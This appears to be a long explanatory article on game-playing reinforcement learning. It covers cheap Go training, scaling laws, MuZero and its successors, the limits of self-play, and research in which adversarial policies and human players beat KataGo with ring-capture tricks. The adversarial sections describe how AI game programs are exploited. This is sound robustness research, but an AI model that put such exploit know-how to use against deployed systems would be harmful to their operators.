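One of Braun's failed shortcuts shows how much the method depends on finished games. An earlier version of his program searched late endgames only briefly and left them out of its main training data. It became bad at turning advantages into wins, and in the worst period around 30% of games reached the length limit without a result. The program labelled every position in those games with a value from a shallow search. These unreliable labels made the network's evaluations less accurate, which made games even harder to finish. Braun fixed the problem by restoring full searches in the endgame, along with several other changes.

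### A Go program for $3,000

Jang reports in *AutoGo* that his best network wins 77% of its games against a recent version of KataGo. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the final training run cost about $3,000, after about $4,000 of exploratory work. The final run looks a thousand times cheaper than AlphaGo Zero, which cost an estimated $3 million.

However, Jang's program learned by playing against KataGo, so it didn't learn from scratch, and its cost leaves out the computation that went into KataGo. The 77% may also overstate its general strength, because a program that trains against one opponent can learn to exploit that opponent's weaknesses. When the podcast was recorded, Jang was still testing whether his system could learn from random play. He pointed out that the first team to achieve something always needs more computation than those who follow. DeepMind, for example, had no strong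 program to train against.

In his preliminary experiments, starting from such a strong opponent made KataGo's extra prediction targets unnecessary, and the choice between a residual network and a transformer made little difference. Training on 9 by 9 boards remained useful because the network quickly learns to judge endgames there, and much of what it learns carries over to the full board. He suggested that even 50,000 games of random play on a small board can produce a fairly good value function. This could shorten the slowest part of learning from scratch, when the search has no reliable values to use.

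### What more computation buys

Researchers have studied how a program's strength changes when the method stays the same and the amount of computation grows. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero models to play Hex on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, varying the size of the network and the length of training. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), he found that Elo rises with the logarithm of training computation, at the same rate on every board size. Each tenfold increase in computation therefore adds the same number of Elo points, until the program approaches perfect play. Jones's best programs played on a par with MoHex, which plays perfectly on boards this small.

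Jones also found that a program with less training can reach the same strength by searching more before each move, and that the amount of extra search it needs is predictable.

In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), Neumann and Gros found a similar pattern in Connect Four and in Pentago, a game about making rows of five. Elo rose with the logarithm of computation in both games, provided the network was the right size for the budget, and the best size grew as a power of the computation available. The rates were similar in the two games. Finding this pattern in three games suggests that it comes from the method rather than from any one game, although all three are much smaller than full-sized Go.

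If the pattern holds on larger boards, experiments that take little compute on small boards can help predict how much compute it takes to master the full game. This is consistent with Braun's doubts, which were about using one game to tune a program for another.

Jang began his project hoping to use scaling laws to build a strong Go program without all of KataGo's special techniques, but he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had not yet succeeded. Bugs in the code that produced his search targets had spoiled his early measurements, and he concluded that researchers need a working program before they can use scaling laws to improve it.

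## Whether the method needs the rules in advance

AlphaGo Zero's search relies on the exact rules of Go, but outside games a program rarely has anything like them. David Silver of DeepMind said in the BBC's *DeepMind's AI agent MuZero could turbocharge YouTube*, "The real world is messy and complicated, and no-one gives us a rulebook".

A tree search compares actions by their consequences, so the program must predict those consequences before it acts. If this requires exact rules, the method can't be used for most practical tasks. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, agree that earlier planning programs have this limitation, and name robotics, industrial control and intelligent assistants among the fields where it prevents their use. Their program MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, learns to predict the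 consequences of its actions from experience.

### Known models, learned models and no model

A model here is anything that predicts what follows from an action. The survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses AlphaGo Zero as its example of planning with a known model, which someone supplies in advance. A program can also learn a model by observing the results of its past actions. Model-free programs such as DQN, DeepMind's early Atari player, instead learn from past play how good each action tends to be in a given situation. They don't predict what the situation will look like afterwards, so they cannot search ahead.

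Before MuZero, programs with known models were the best at chess and Go, and model-free programs were the best at Atari games. Programs with learned models had done poorly at both the board games and Atari. One reason is that planning chains many predictions together, and the errors accumulate quickly, as *Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for High-Dimensional Problems, a Survey* (2020) points out. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, it gets ten steps in a row right only about 60% of the time. Many of these models also tried to predict every pixel of the next image, though most of the pixels have no bearing on what to do.

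### How MuZero searches without the rules

MuZero predicts only what its search uses. It has three parts, all neural networks:

s⁰ = h(past observations)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The representation function h turns observations, such as recent board positions or screen images, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function f outputs move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does, but its input is a hidden state instead of a board.

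The search is close to AlphaZero's. It starts from s⁰ and follows the PUCT formula down the tree until it reaches an untried action, then runs g once to create the new hidden state and f once to evaluate it. In an invented example from the video game Ms. Pac-Man, a simulation tries "left" and then "up". The dynamics function predicts 10 points for the first action and none for the second, and f gives the resulting state a value of 300. MuZero discounts later rewards in Atari by a factor of 0.997 per step, so the line is worth 10 + 0.997² × 300, or about 308. The search includes this figure in its average for "left". Because Atari scores can be of any size, MuZero uses the highest and lowest values in the current tree to rescale these averages to between 0 and 1 before adding the PUCT bonus.

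To train the three parts, MuZero takes a stretch of real play. It runs h on the observations at the start of the stretch, then runs g five times with the actions that the program actually took. At each step it compares three predictions with what happened:

- the move probabilities, with the search's visit counts at that point in the game;
- the reward, with the reward the program received;
- the value, with the final result in a board game, or in Atari with the next ten rewards plus the search's estimate of what follows them.

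Training uses the errors to adjust all three networks together. MuZero never has to reconstruct the board or the screen from a hidden state, and the hidden state doesn't have to match the true state of the game in any way. Two positions that look different but call for the same play can have the same hidden state.

MuZero's search uses the rules only at its starting point, where it looks up the legal moves in the actual position. Deeper in the tree it relies on the network, which soon learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur. The search can continue past the end of a game. In training, MuZero treats a finished game as a state that lasts forever, so the network learns to keep predicting the same result.

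Schrittwieser and colleagues write that MuZero has no knowledge of the rules, which is true of the search but not quite of the whole system. Engineers still designed the input and move encoding for each board game. For chess, they also relied on their knowledge of the rules when they lengthened the history in the input from 8 positions to 100 so that the network could predict draws correctly.

### Results in board games and Atari

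MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go, with a somewhat smaller network. In a more demanding test, the team checked whether the learned model still worked in searches much longer than the ones used in training, which took about 0.1 seconds. With up to 10 seconds per move in Go, MuZero gained as much from the extra time as AlphaZero did with the exact rules.

The Atari results matter more for generality, because AlphaZero could not have played these games without changes. They have one player, they give points along the way, and the program sees only the screen. MuZero used the same algorithm for all 57 games in the standard collection, training afresh on each. On the usual human-normalised scale, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester's score, MuZero's median was 2,041% and its mean 4,999%. The best earlier program, R2D2, which was model-free,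 had a median of 1,921% and a mean of 4,025%. MuZero did better than R2D2 in 42 games.

These percentages are less impressive than they sound. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the human baseline is a person with two hours of play, and that even later agents averaging above 10,000% remain far behind human world records. MuZero also fell short of the human tester in six games. It scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, almost nothing in Venture, and 22% of the human level in Private Eye, and it did worse than random play in Skiing and Solaris. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player must do many things right before scoring any points, and a program that never finds a reward cannot learn which states are valuable.

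MuZero needed 20 billion frames of each game, or more than ten years of continuous play, but this took only 12 hours because many copies ran at once. A second version, MuZero Reanalyze, learned from 200 million frames, about 39 days of play. It searches positions from earlier play again with the latest network, which provides better training targets without new play. Its median score was 731%, compared with 431% for the best model-free program with the same amount of experience.

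The learned model removes one of the two obstacles a robot would face, because the search can run its simulations inside the network. But the robot would still have to act in the real world to collect the experience from which the model learns. In Go and Atari, a perfect simulator supplied that experience, so MuZero's results don't show that the method works without one.

### Learning from two hours of play

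The amount of real experience needed can be much smaller. Researchers test this with Atari 100k, which gives a program 100,000 actions in each of 26 Atari games. At four frames per action, that is about two hours of play per game. Ordinary MuZero does badly, with a mean score of 56% and a median of 23%.

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, built a version called EfficientZero that reached a mean of 194% and a median of 109%. They made three additions:

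- *A consistency target.* Rewards and values are single numbers, which give the dynamics function little to learn from. EfficientZero also trains the predicted hidden state to resemble the one that h produces from the next real screen.
- *Predicting total reward.* In Pong it is easy to see that a player who stands still will miss the ball, but hard to say on which frame the point will be lost. EfficientZero predicts the sum of rewards over several steps instead of the reward at each step.
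- *Correcting old experience.* With so little data, the program has to reuse games that it played when it was weaker. For older games, EfficientZero uses fewer of the recorded rewards and runs a new search with the current network to estimate the rest.

Removing the consistency target lowered the median the most, to 34%, compared with 55% without the second addition and 84% without the third. The team also trained a decoder to turn hidden states back into images. It could recover the basic picture from EfficientZero's predicted states, but not from those of a version trained without the consistency target. Letting MuZero's hidden states leave out the screen's appearance therefore seems to be an advantage only when experience is plentiful.

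EfficientZero beat the human tester in 14 of the 26 games. A few very high scores raise its mean. Breakout alone, at over 1,400% of the human level, accounts for more than a quarter of it. In Frostbite, the game that Lake and colleagues used to show how slowly DQN learned, EfficientZero reached only about 5%. MuZero had reached almost 15,000% in the same game, but with 50,000 times as much experience.

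Atari 100k also leaves out most of the hardest games. MuZero fell short of the human tester in six games after 20 billion frames, and the test includes only one of them, Private Eye. EfficientZero scored 97 points in that game, against the tester's 69,571. EfficientZero therefore learned about half of a fairly favourable set of games as quickly as a person, but this does not show that it learns Atari games in general as quickly as people do.

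Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, improved on these scores and compared them with those of other kinds of program.

| Program | How it uses a model | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Tree search in a learned model | 56% | 23% |
| DreamerV3 | Trains on imagined play, without tree search | 112% | 49% |
| EfficientZero | Tree search in a learned model | 194% | 109% |
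| BBF | No planning | 225% | 92% |
| EfficientZero V2 | Tree search in a learned model | 243% | 129% |

BBF performs nearly as well as EfficientZero V2 without search, although it uses a larger network and trains more often on each piece of experience. Searching a learned model is evidently not the only way to learn quickly from little experience.

In July 2025, *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* still named EfficientZero V2 as the best program on the test, and later work has not clearly overtaken it. Much of that work builds on its rivals. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) raises BBF's average score from 1,092 to 1,205 in the game Alien and from 214 to 292 in Amidar. EfficientZero V2 scored higher in Alien (1,558) but lower in Amidar (185). *NASDAQ* (2026) describes another model-free program, which scored 17 points in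 Breakout, compared with 400 for EfficientZero V2. *From Observations to Events* (2026) gives DreamerV3 and similar programs the ability to pick out important events.

### Chance, many actions and robots

MuZero's dynamics function predicts exactly one next state for each action. This is enough for chess but not for a game with dice, where the search has to consider possible rolls as well as moves. Schrittwieser and colleagues left environments with chance to later work, and a DeepMind team led by Ioannis Antonoglou published a version for them in 2021. Games with hidden information, such as poker, raise a different problem that a better model alone does not solve.

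Large sets of actions are another difficulty, because a search can't try them all. Gumbel MuZero, which uses Danihelka and colleagues' search method, tries a small random selection. But it still has to select from a list, and a robot's movements can't all be listed because a joint can turn by any amount. Ye and colleagues got around this by dividing each joint's range into five settings. That works for one or two joints, but six joints give 15,625 combinations, so they tried EfficientZero on only three simple control tasks.

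Sampled MuZero, another DeepMind extension, avoids the list by drawing possible actions from the network's policy and searching only among those. EfficientZero V2 builds on this approach. Its policy is a bell curve over possible movements, and the search draws some candidates from that curve and others from a flatter version of it, so that it also includes movements that are unlikely under the policy. In the team's experiments, this search did better with 8 simulations per action than Sampled MuZero's did with 50.

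Wang and colleagues tested the program on 20 control tasks with simulated bodies, such as making a two-legged figure walk, allowing between 50,000 and 200,000 actions for each. Given only camera images, the program averaged 726 out of 1,000, against 499 for DreamerV3. Given the positions and speeds of the body's parts directly, it averaged 723, slightly below the 741 of TD-MPC2, a program that plans in a learned model without a tree. The method can therefore handle continuous movement in simulation, but the team left tests on real robots for future work.

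### How accurate the learned model is

MuZero's scores don't show how much of its success comes from the model. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) examines this using 80 MuZero programs trained on three tasks that involve no chance: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and playing Breakout. It compares the rewards each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence actually earned.

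Predictions a step or two ahead were almost perfect, but the errors grew with every further step. They were also larger for sequences that the program was unlikely to choose. This is expected, because the model learns from the program's own play, which consists mostly of its usual actions. In the first two tasks, models from early in training were especially poor at evaluating the better policies that the same program developed later. A search using such a model can easily miss a much better way to play, because the model misjudges how good it is.

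To find out what the model could contribute by itself, the team removed the network's usual guidance from the search. They replaced the value estimates with rollouts inside the model and gave every action the same initial probability. This unguided search worked to some extent in the pole task and failed completely in the other two, though it did far better with the real rules. When the team restored the network's move probabilities but not its values, planning did slightly better than the policy alone in the first two tasks and no better in Breakout.

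He and colleagues conclude that the move probabilities save time in MuZero, as in AlphaZero, by directing the search to promising moves, but also keep the search among actions for which the model is accurate. This probably explains why MuZero could search for 10 seconds in Go without being misled, since even a long search spends most of its time on moves like those the program has played. The experiments tested the original MuZero on three small tasks, so they don't show how accurate the model is in EfficientZero, which adds a training target.

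The complaint that these programs can't adapt to new rules applies more strongly to MuZero than to AlphaGo Zero, because even MuZero's search would keep predicting the consequences of moves under the old rules until it had played enough games under the new ones to learn them.

### What the search contributes

*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) measured the value of the search by removing it from different parts of MuZero. It used eight tasks, including 9 by 9 Go, two Atari games, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and three simulated bodies. In the table, 0% is an untrained network and 100% is the complete program.

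| Where MuZero uses the full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (it looks only one step ahead to compute training targets) | 46.7% |
| To compute training targets | 68.5% |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| For both | 90.3% |
| For both, and when playing after training | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search comes during training. Search supplies better targets, as in AlphaGo Zero, and leads the program into more instructive situations. In most tasks, a search only two steps deep trained the network about as well as a deep one, and even in Go it did reasonably well. After training, search made a large difference only in 9 by 9 Go and in Acrobot, the task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, so the large gap between AlphaGo Zero with and without search is not typical of other tasks.

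Replacing the learned model with the real simulator after training raised the median score by only about two percentage points. Ms. Pac-Man was an exception. Its score more than doubled with long searches, but the simulator also included information that a player can't see, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible.

An accurate model wasn't enough by itself either. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced the guided search with one that tries every action in turn, performance collapsed even with the real simulator, because the value estimates were unreliable for actions the program rarely took. In their tests on unfamiliar mazes in a simplified Ms. Pac-Man, searching with the real simulator helped somewhat, but much less than training on those mazes would have. So on most of these tasks, MuZero loses little by lacking the exact rules, and the quality of the policy and value estimates matters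 more.

### Video compression and computer memory

DeepMind's best-known practical use of MuZero is compressing YouTube videos. For each frame, software compressing a video in the VP9 format chooses a number from 0 to 255 that sets how much detail to discard. The aim is the best picture within a size limit. Choices for early frames affect later ones, since data used on a quiet opening is not available for a busy ending.

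*MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression* (Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of two versions of its program on 3,062 five-second clips. At equal picture quality, measured by the error in each pixel, the files were on average 4.7% and 6.3% smaller than those of the standard software. When quality was measured by VMAF, which is designed to reflect what viewers notice, they were only 0.5% and 1.9% smaller. *YouTube video streaming now using A.I. that mastered chess and Go* (Kahn, 2022) reports a 4% average saving in data on YouTube itself, with no noticeable loss of quality.

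The team had to change a good deal to make this work. Some videos are much harder to compress than others, so a raw quality score would be a poor reward. They made compression something like a game with a winner by giving the program +1 when it did better than its own recent average on the same video and size limit, and −1 when it did worse. They designed a new network for the statistics that the compression software produces, and trained it to predict several further measurements, which they found crucial for learning the dynamics. Searching for every frame would take too long, so the program uses search only in training. The finished program picks the setting that its policy network rates highest.

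DeepMind also applied MuZero to the memory of its parent company's AI chips. A chip has a small amount of fast memory, and software must decide which data to keep there at each point in a program. *Optimizing Memory Mapping Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats this as a single-player game. MuZero found a better arrangement than the existing software for 33 of 60 programs, one of which ran 87% faster, but the average gain was 0.59%. The average rose to 4.05% when the team combined MuZero with the rules of thumb already in use. The task also required a special network and a mechanism to keep MuZero from reaching arrangements that can't be completed.

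Both projects support the claim that MuZero is a general algorithm in the sense that engineers can refit it for quite different tasks, but not that one unchanged program can handle them all. They are also favourable cases in one respect, since a computer can easily compress a video or rearrange memory over and over. The Decoder reports a use further from these conditions, in which the US Air Force let ARTUµ, an algorithm based on MuZero, control an aircraft's sensors and tactical navigation in flight.

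## What self-play needs from a task, and where it fails

MuZero's search doesn't need the rules of a board game, but the program still learns the game as AlphaGo Zero did, by playing both sides itself. Self-play gives it as many games as its computing power allows, and an opponent of the right strength. A beginner who plays only champions loses every time, so a value network trained on the beginner's positions would learn to predict −1 everywhere, and its predictions wouldn't distinguish good moves from bad. In self-play the two sides are always evenly matched, so the results stay informative however strong the program becomes.

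A program trained by self-play may face opponents that play quite differently from itself. Four properties of Go reduce this problem: it has two sides, it is zero-sum, both players have perfect information, and a version that beats its predecessor usually beats older versions too. Many tasks lack at least one of these properties.

### Why playing oneself can be enough

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least a certain average result, called the value of the game, against any opponent. If the players take turns to go first, someone who follows such a strategy at least breaks even on average. Some games have several equilibria, but a player can pick any of them because they all give the same guarantee. A program can therefore look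 for an equilibrium by itself, without knowing anything about its future opponents.

The exploitability of a strategy is how much the best counter-strategy gains beyond the value of the game. It is zero at an equilibrium. Nobody can calculate it for a game as large as Go, but researchers can show that a program is highly exploitable by training an opponent solely to beat it.

Theorists have proved that some idealised forms of self-play reach an equilibrium. In one of them, fictitious play, each player responds to the opponent's average play so far. There is no such proof for AlphaGo Zero, and it learns only about the positions that come up in its own games.

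### When players hide information

AlphaGo Zero's search assumes that the value of a position doesn't depend on what the players would have done in other positions. This is true of Go under perfect play, but not of games with hidden information, such as rock-paper-scissors.

*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) uses a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner takes one point from the loser, or two if either player chose scissors. The equilibrium is to choose rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Suppose the first player writes down a choice and the second answers without seeing it. If the first player always writes "rock", the second will learn to answer with paper, and the position after "rock" is worth −1 to the first player. If both players use the equilibrium mix, the same position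 is worth 0, because rock loses one point to paper 40% of the time and wins two points from scissors 20% of the time. The position's value therefore depends on how often the first player would have written something else.

A search like AlphaGo Zero's fails here even with a perfect value network. It looks one move ahead and finds three positions that are each worth 0 at equilibrium, so it can't distinguish the right mix from writing "rock" every time. Poker has the same difficulty. Raising with a weak hand works only if the player also raises with strong ones, since otherwise the opponent has no reason to fold.

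The program in the 2020 paper, ReBeL, fixes the search by changing what counts as a position. The paper describes a game in which each player holds one of 52 cards. The players tell a referee how likely they would be to fold, call or raise with each possible card, and the referee, who can see the cards, acts for them. Everyone hears these announcements and sees the resulting actions, so they can all work out how likely each player is to hold each card. These probabilities, together with the public events of the game, form a public belief state. In a two-player zero-sum game, a public belief state does have a single value, so a program can search through these states and train a network to evaluate them.

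However, these states are very large. A player in Texas hold'em has 1,326 possible hands, and a "move" in ReBeL's version of the game has to specify what the player would do with each of them. A search that counts visits to each move can't list them all. ReBeL instead uses counterfactual regret minimisation, a method from earlier poker programs. It goes through the next part of the game many times, and after each pass it raises the probability, for each hand, of the actions that would have done better. The results train the value network, which guides later searches.

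ReBeL played 7,500 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against Dong Kim, a leading specialist, and won by an average of 0.165 big blinds a hand (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). The margin is still considerably uncertain after that many hands. ReBeL used much less poker knowledge than its predecessors. Brown and colleagues also proved that their method converges to an equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game, and they note that it becomes similar to AlphaZero when no information is hidden from the players.

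*Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2023) used one algorithm for chess, Go, hold'em and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives hunt a fugitive they can rarely see. Its search tree grows towards promising lines of play, as AlphaZero's does, while regret minimisation computes the strategy inside the tree. The algorithm beat the strongest openly available poker program and the best Scotland Yard program. It played chess and Go well, but AlphaZero remained much stronger at Go. A search and a network that improve each other therefore also work in games with hidden information, but AlphaGo Zero's particular search does not.

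Belief states also become unmanageable when players can hide too much. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, which allows too many possibilities to list. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that reached the level of human experts by self-play without any search. The program is evidence for self-play but not for AlphaGo Zero's loop, which also relies on search.

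### When strategies beat each other in a circle

A program that always plays rock can train against itself and learn to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version beats the one before, but the program never gets better overall.

Perfect information doesn't rule out such circles during training. *GARIP* (2026) tests self-play in several small games by freezing a trained program and training a fresh opponent against it. In Connect Four and Othello, programs were harder to exploit when training also pulled them towards a moving reference, such as a running average of their past versions. In a simpler game played by dropping pieces on a 3 by 4 board, where training didn't go in circles, this addition only made the program weaker.

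StarCraft II adds hidden information and a great many strategies that counter one another. For example, an early attack can beat a player who invests in the economy but lose to one who prepares a defence. *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how DeepMind handled this by training its program, AlphaStar, in a league of agents with different jobs. The main agents tried to beat everyone. They played against themselves and past members of the league, and were matched more often with opponents they found difficult. Other agents, called exploiters, only had to find weaknesses, either in the current main agents or in the league as a whole. An exploiter could rely on a trick that would fail against any other opponent, and the main agents would then have to learn to beat it.

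AlphaStar also needed human games. It began by imitating 971,000 of them, and later training penalised it for moving too far from human play. Random actions in StarCraft almost never form a sensible plan, so a program that starts from random play has little chance of discovering most good strategies. The finished agents ranked above 99.8% of active players with each of the game's three races. AlphaStar used no tree search and started from human data, so its success is weak evidence about whether AlphaGo Zero's method would work in StarCraft.

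Training in a league makes a program harder to exploit, but it can still be exploited. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests league training in the fighting game Street Fighter, along with a related method called PSRO, which keeps adding counter-strategies to a population. Both helped produce policies that were harder to exploit than one trained only in single-player mode. Yet a newly trained exploiter eventually beat every policy more than half the time.

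### When players share interests

The guarantee behind self-play also disappears when the players want the same thing. Everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right, but a driver who learned one rule can't use it in a country that follows the other. A program that plays only with itself settles on one convention and never encounters players who use a different one.

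Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own, and give each other a limited number of hints. Through self-play, a program and its copy can develop a convention, such as using a hint about blue to mean "discard your oldest card". In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) tested a strong program that averaged about 24 out of 25 points with its training partner. When they paired versions trained separately by the same method, the average fell to about 2.5, because the versions couldn't interpret one another's hints.

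"'Other-Play' for Zero-Shot Coordination" describes a training method for the card game Hanabi that relabels the colours at random for one partner, so that the players can't give an arbitrary meaning to blue. Together with an extra prediction task, this raised the score between separately trained partners to about 22. With human partners, the new program averaged about 16 points, compared with 9 for an ordinary self-play program. People still use conventions that a program can't discover by playing alone.

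Diplomacy comes close to a controlled experiment because it has versions for different numbers of players. In the full game, seven players compete for control of Europe, and each needs help from some of the others to make much progress. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program without human games on a version that doesn't allow messages between players. It became superhuman with two players, but with seven it learned a style of play that didn't fit with how programs trained on human games played, and it did badly among them.

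In 2022 an overlapping group kept the self-play but penalised the program for departing from how people play. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human players, two versions of this program both scored higher on average than every person who had played more than two games. Human data were useful here for a different reason than in StarCraft. The program learned from them which of several workable conventions its partners would follow, which it could not have learned from more self-play.

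### How to beat a superhuman Go program

Go has none of these complications, so self-play should work best there. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* by training programs solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

Their adversary learns much as AlphaZero does, with two main changes. It plays against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself, and it trains only on its own moves, because the aim is to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. At positions in its search where KataGo is to move, it uses KataGo's network to predict the reply. The team could run that network on any position but could not see its weights. An adversary that starts from random play would lose every game against full-strength KataGo, so the team trained it first against earlier, weaker versions, and then against versions that searched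 more and more.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. This was close to a technicality, since KataGo treated some of the adversary's stones as dead when they still counted under the Tromp-Taylor rules it was using. The team then forbade KataGo to pass until passing could no longer affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

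A new adversary, trained against the corrected program, exposed a much more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often falls only one move before the capture.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
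| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The adversary used 600 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans with 4,096. More search helps KataGo, but it is not a practical defence, because with 10 million simulations KataGo can take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, so it didn't win simply by training for longer.

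KataGo beats human professionals and the adversary beats KataGo, but human amateurs can beat the adversary, so it didn't win by playing good Go either. The three form a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. According to an earlier theory, games such as Go have fewer of these circles as players get stronger. That may be true among players who try to play well in the ordinary sense, but evidently not among all opponents.

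People can copy the strategy. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong Go player, learned it by studying the adversary's games. Playing without help from a computer, he then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

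Other superhuman Go programs share the weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but the adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's replies, which were often wrong for these opponents. People who understood the adversary's strategy did better, beating both programs and the Chinese program FineArt. Wang and colleagues leave open whether Go programs are unusually vulnerable compared with programs for other games.

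### The match against Shin Jin-seo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, from South Korea, beat KataGo by two games to one. His win differs from Pelrine's in almost every respect. Shin received a two-stone handicap. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the second game, puts its value at about 17 points. He had five hours per game, then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during Shin's turns.

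Shin lost the first game to KataGo heavily and won the second by four and a half points. He won the third by eleven and a half, as 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports. In the second game he chose a large opening sequence that settled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. 서울신문's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) credits his comeback to playing for territory and avoiding fights.

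These are sound methods for protecting a lead, and would make sense against any stronger opponent. Shin needed two extra stones to win two games out of three, whereas Pelrine could give his opponent nine and still win. Shin's match therefore gives a rough idea of how far KataGo is ahead of the best human in ordinary play under those time limits, although three games can't measure that precisely. Pelrine's games are almost no help in measuring that gap, but they show that a program can be far ahead in ordinary play and still lose to a person who knows which positions it misjudges.

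### Why self-play missed the weakness

Self-play didn't correct this mistake, although in principle it should find and correct mistakes that lose games. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a 2024 post about later experiments, KataGo's developer explains that ring-shaped groups rarely occur when the program plays itself, so its network gets too little data to learn how to judge them. What it learns about other fights between surrounded groups doesn't carry over well enough. There are also a huge number of variations, depending on the size of the ring, the stones inside it, and how many empty points each group has left, and an adversary only has to find one that works.

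The same developer had earlier suspected convolution, because its filters are so much smaller than the rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this by training a Go program by self-play with a transformer instead of a convolutional network. They estimated that it reached the level of top humans, but only with very long searches. An adversary adapted to it still won 78% of games with the same ring strategy. They concluded that convolution was not the cause and that self-play was a likely one, because a program whose only opponent is a copy of itself may explore little.

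Self-play can't be the whole explanation. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* tested two networks that had learned full-sized Go from a million human games, without any self-play. On 24 games from Wang and colleagues' attack, the convolutional network had a measured 70% probability of falling for it, compared with 24% for a network that mixed convolution with transformer layers. Human games presumably contain few large rings too. The more general cause seems to be that a network misjudges positions that are rare in its training data, and in self-play the program's own habits determine which positions are rare.

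This also limits what AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 victory can prove. The match showed that it was far stronger than an earlier AlphaGo program, but neither program was searching for positions unlike those the other had trained on. Nobody has run such an attack on AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind never released, but the programs that people have beaten this way use essentially the same method.

### Whether training can remove such weaknesses

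Once engineers know about a weakness, they can try to train the program against it. Millions of ordinary training games had not taught KataGo to defend against ring attacks, so in December 2022 its developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which such an attack was already under way. Within months the original adversary had almost stopped winning, even when KataGo used only a few simulations per move.

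The correction did not protect against new versions of the attack. Wang and colleagues, and later Tseng and colleagues, continued training their adversaries against the improved programs. Tseng and colleagues also tried a more thorough defence, training the adversary and the defender in turn for nine rounds, with 18% of the defender's training games played against the latest adversary.

| Defended program | Its simulations per move | New adversary's win rate |
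|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same programme of training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same programme of training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

All four adversaries in the table still used rings, in variations that look similar to a human player. Another adversary found an unrelated trick that won 91% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo using 512 simulations. It offers KataGo a seemingly harmless chance to give up two stones and take one back, but the rule against repeating a position forbids the recapture. That rule almost never matters, and KataGo's developer found that the network's predictions in these positions didn't change when he changed the rule.

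The defences did make attacks require more computation. Against the program from the nine-round experiment, a separately trained adversary won 81% of games when the defender used 512 simulations, but only 4% when it used 4,096. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defender against them, so a more efficient way to generate attacks could make the defence much more thorough. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that enough of this training would eventually make exploiting KataGo take a prohibitive amount of computation. Tseng and colleagues also suggest training with a population of different opponents, as AlphaStar did, or letting a program keep learning while people attack it. KataGo's weights were frozen in all these matches, so it could not learn from losing a large ring as a human would.

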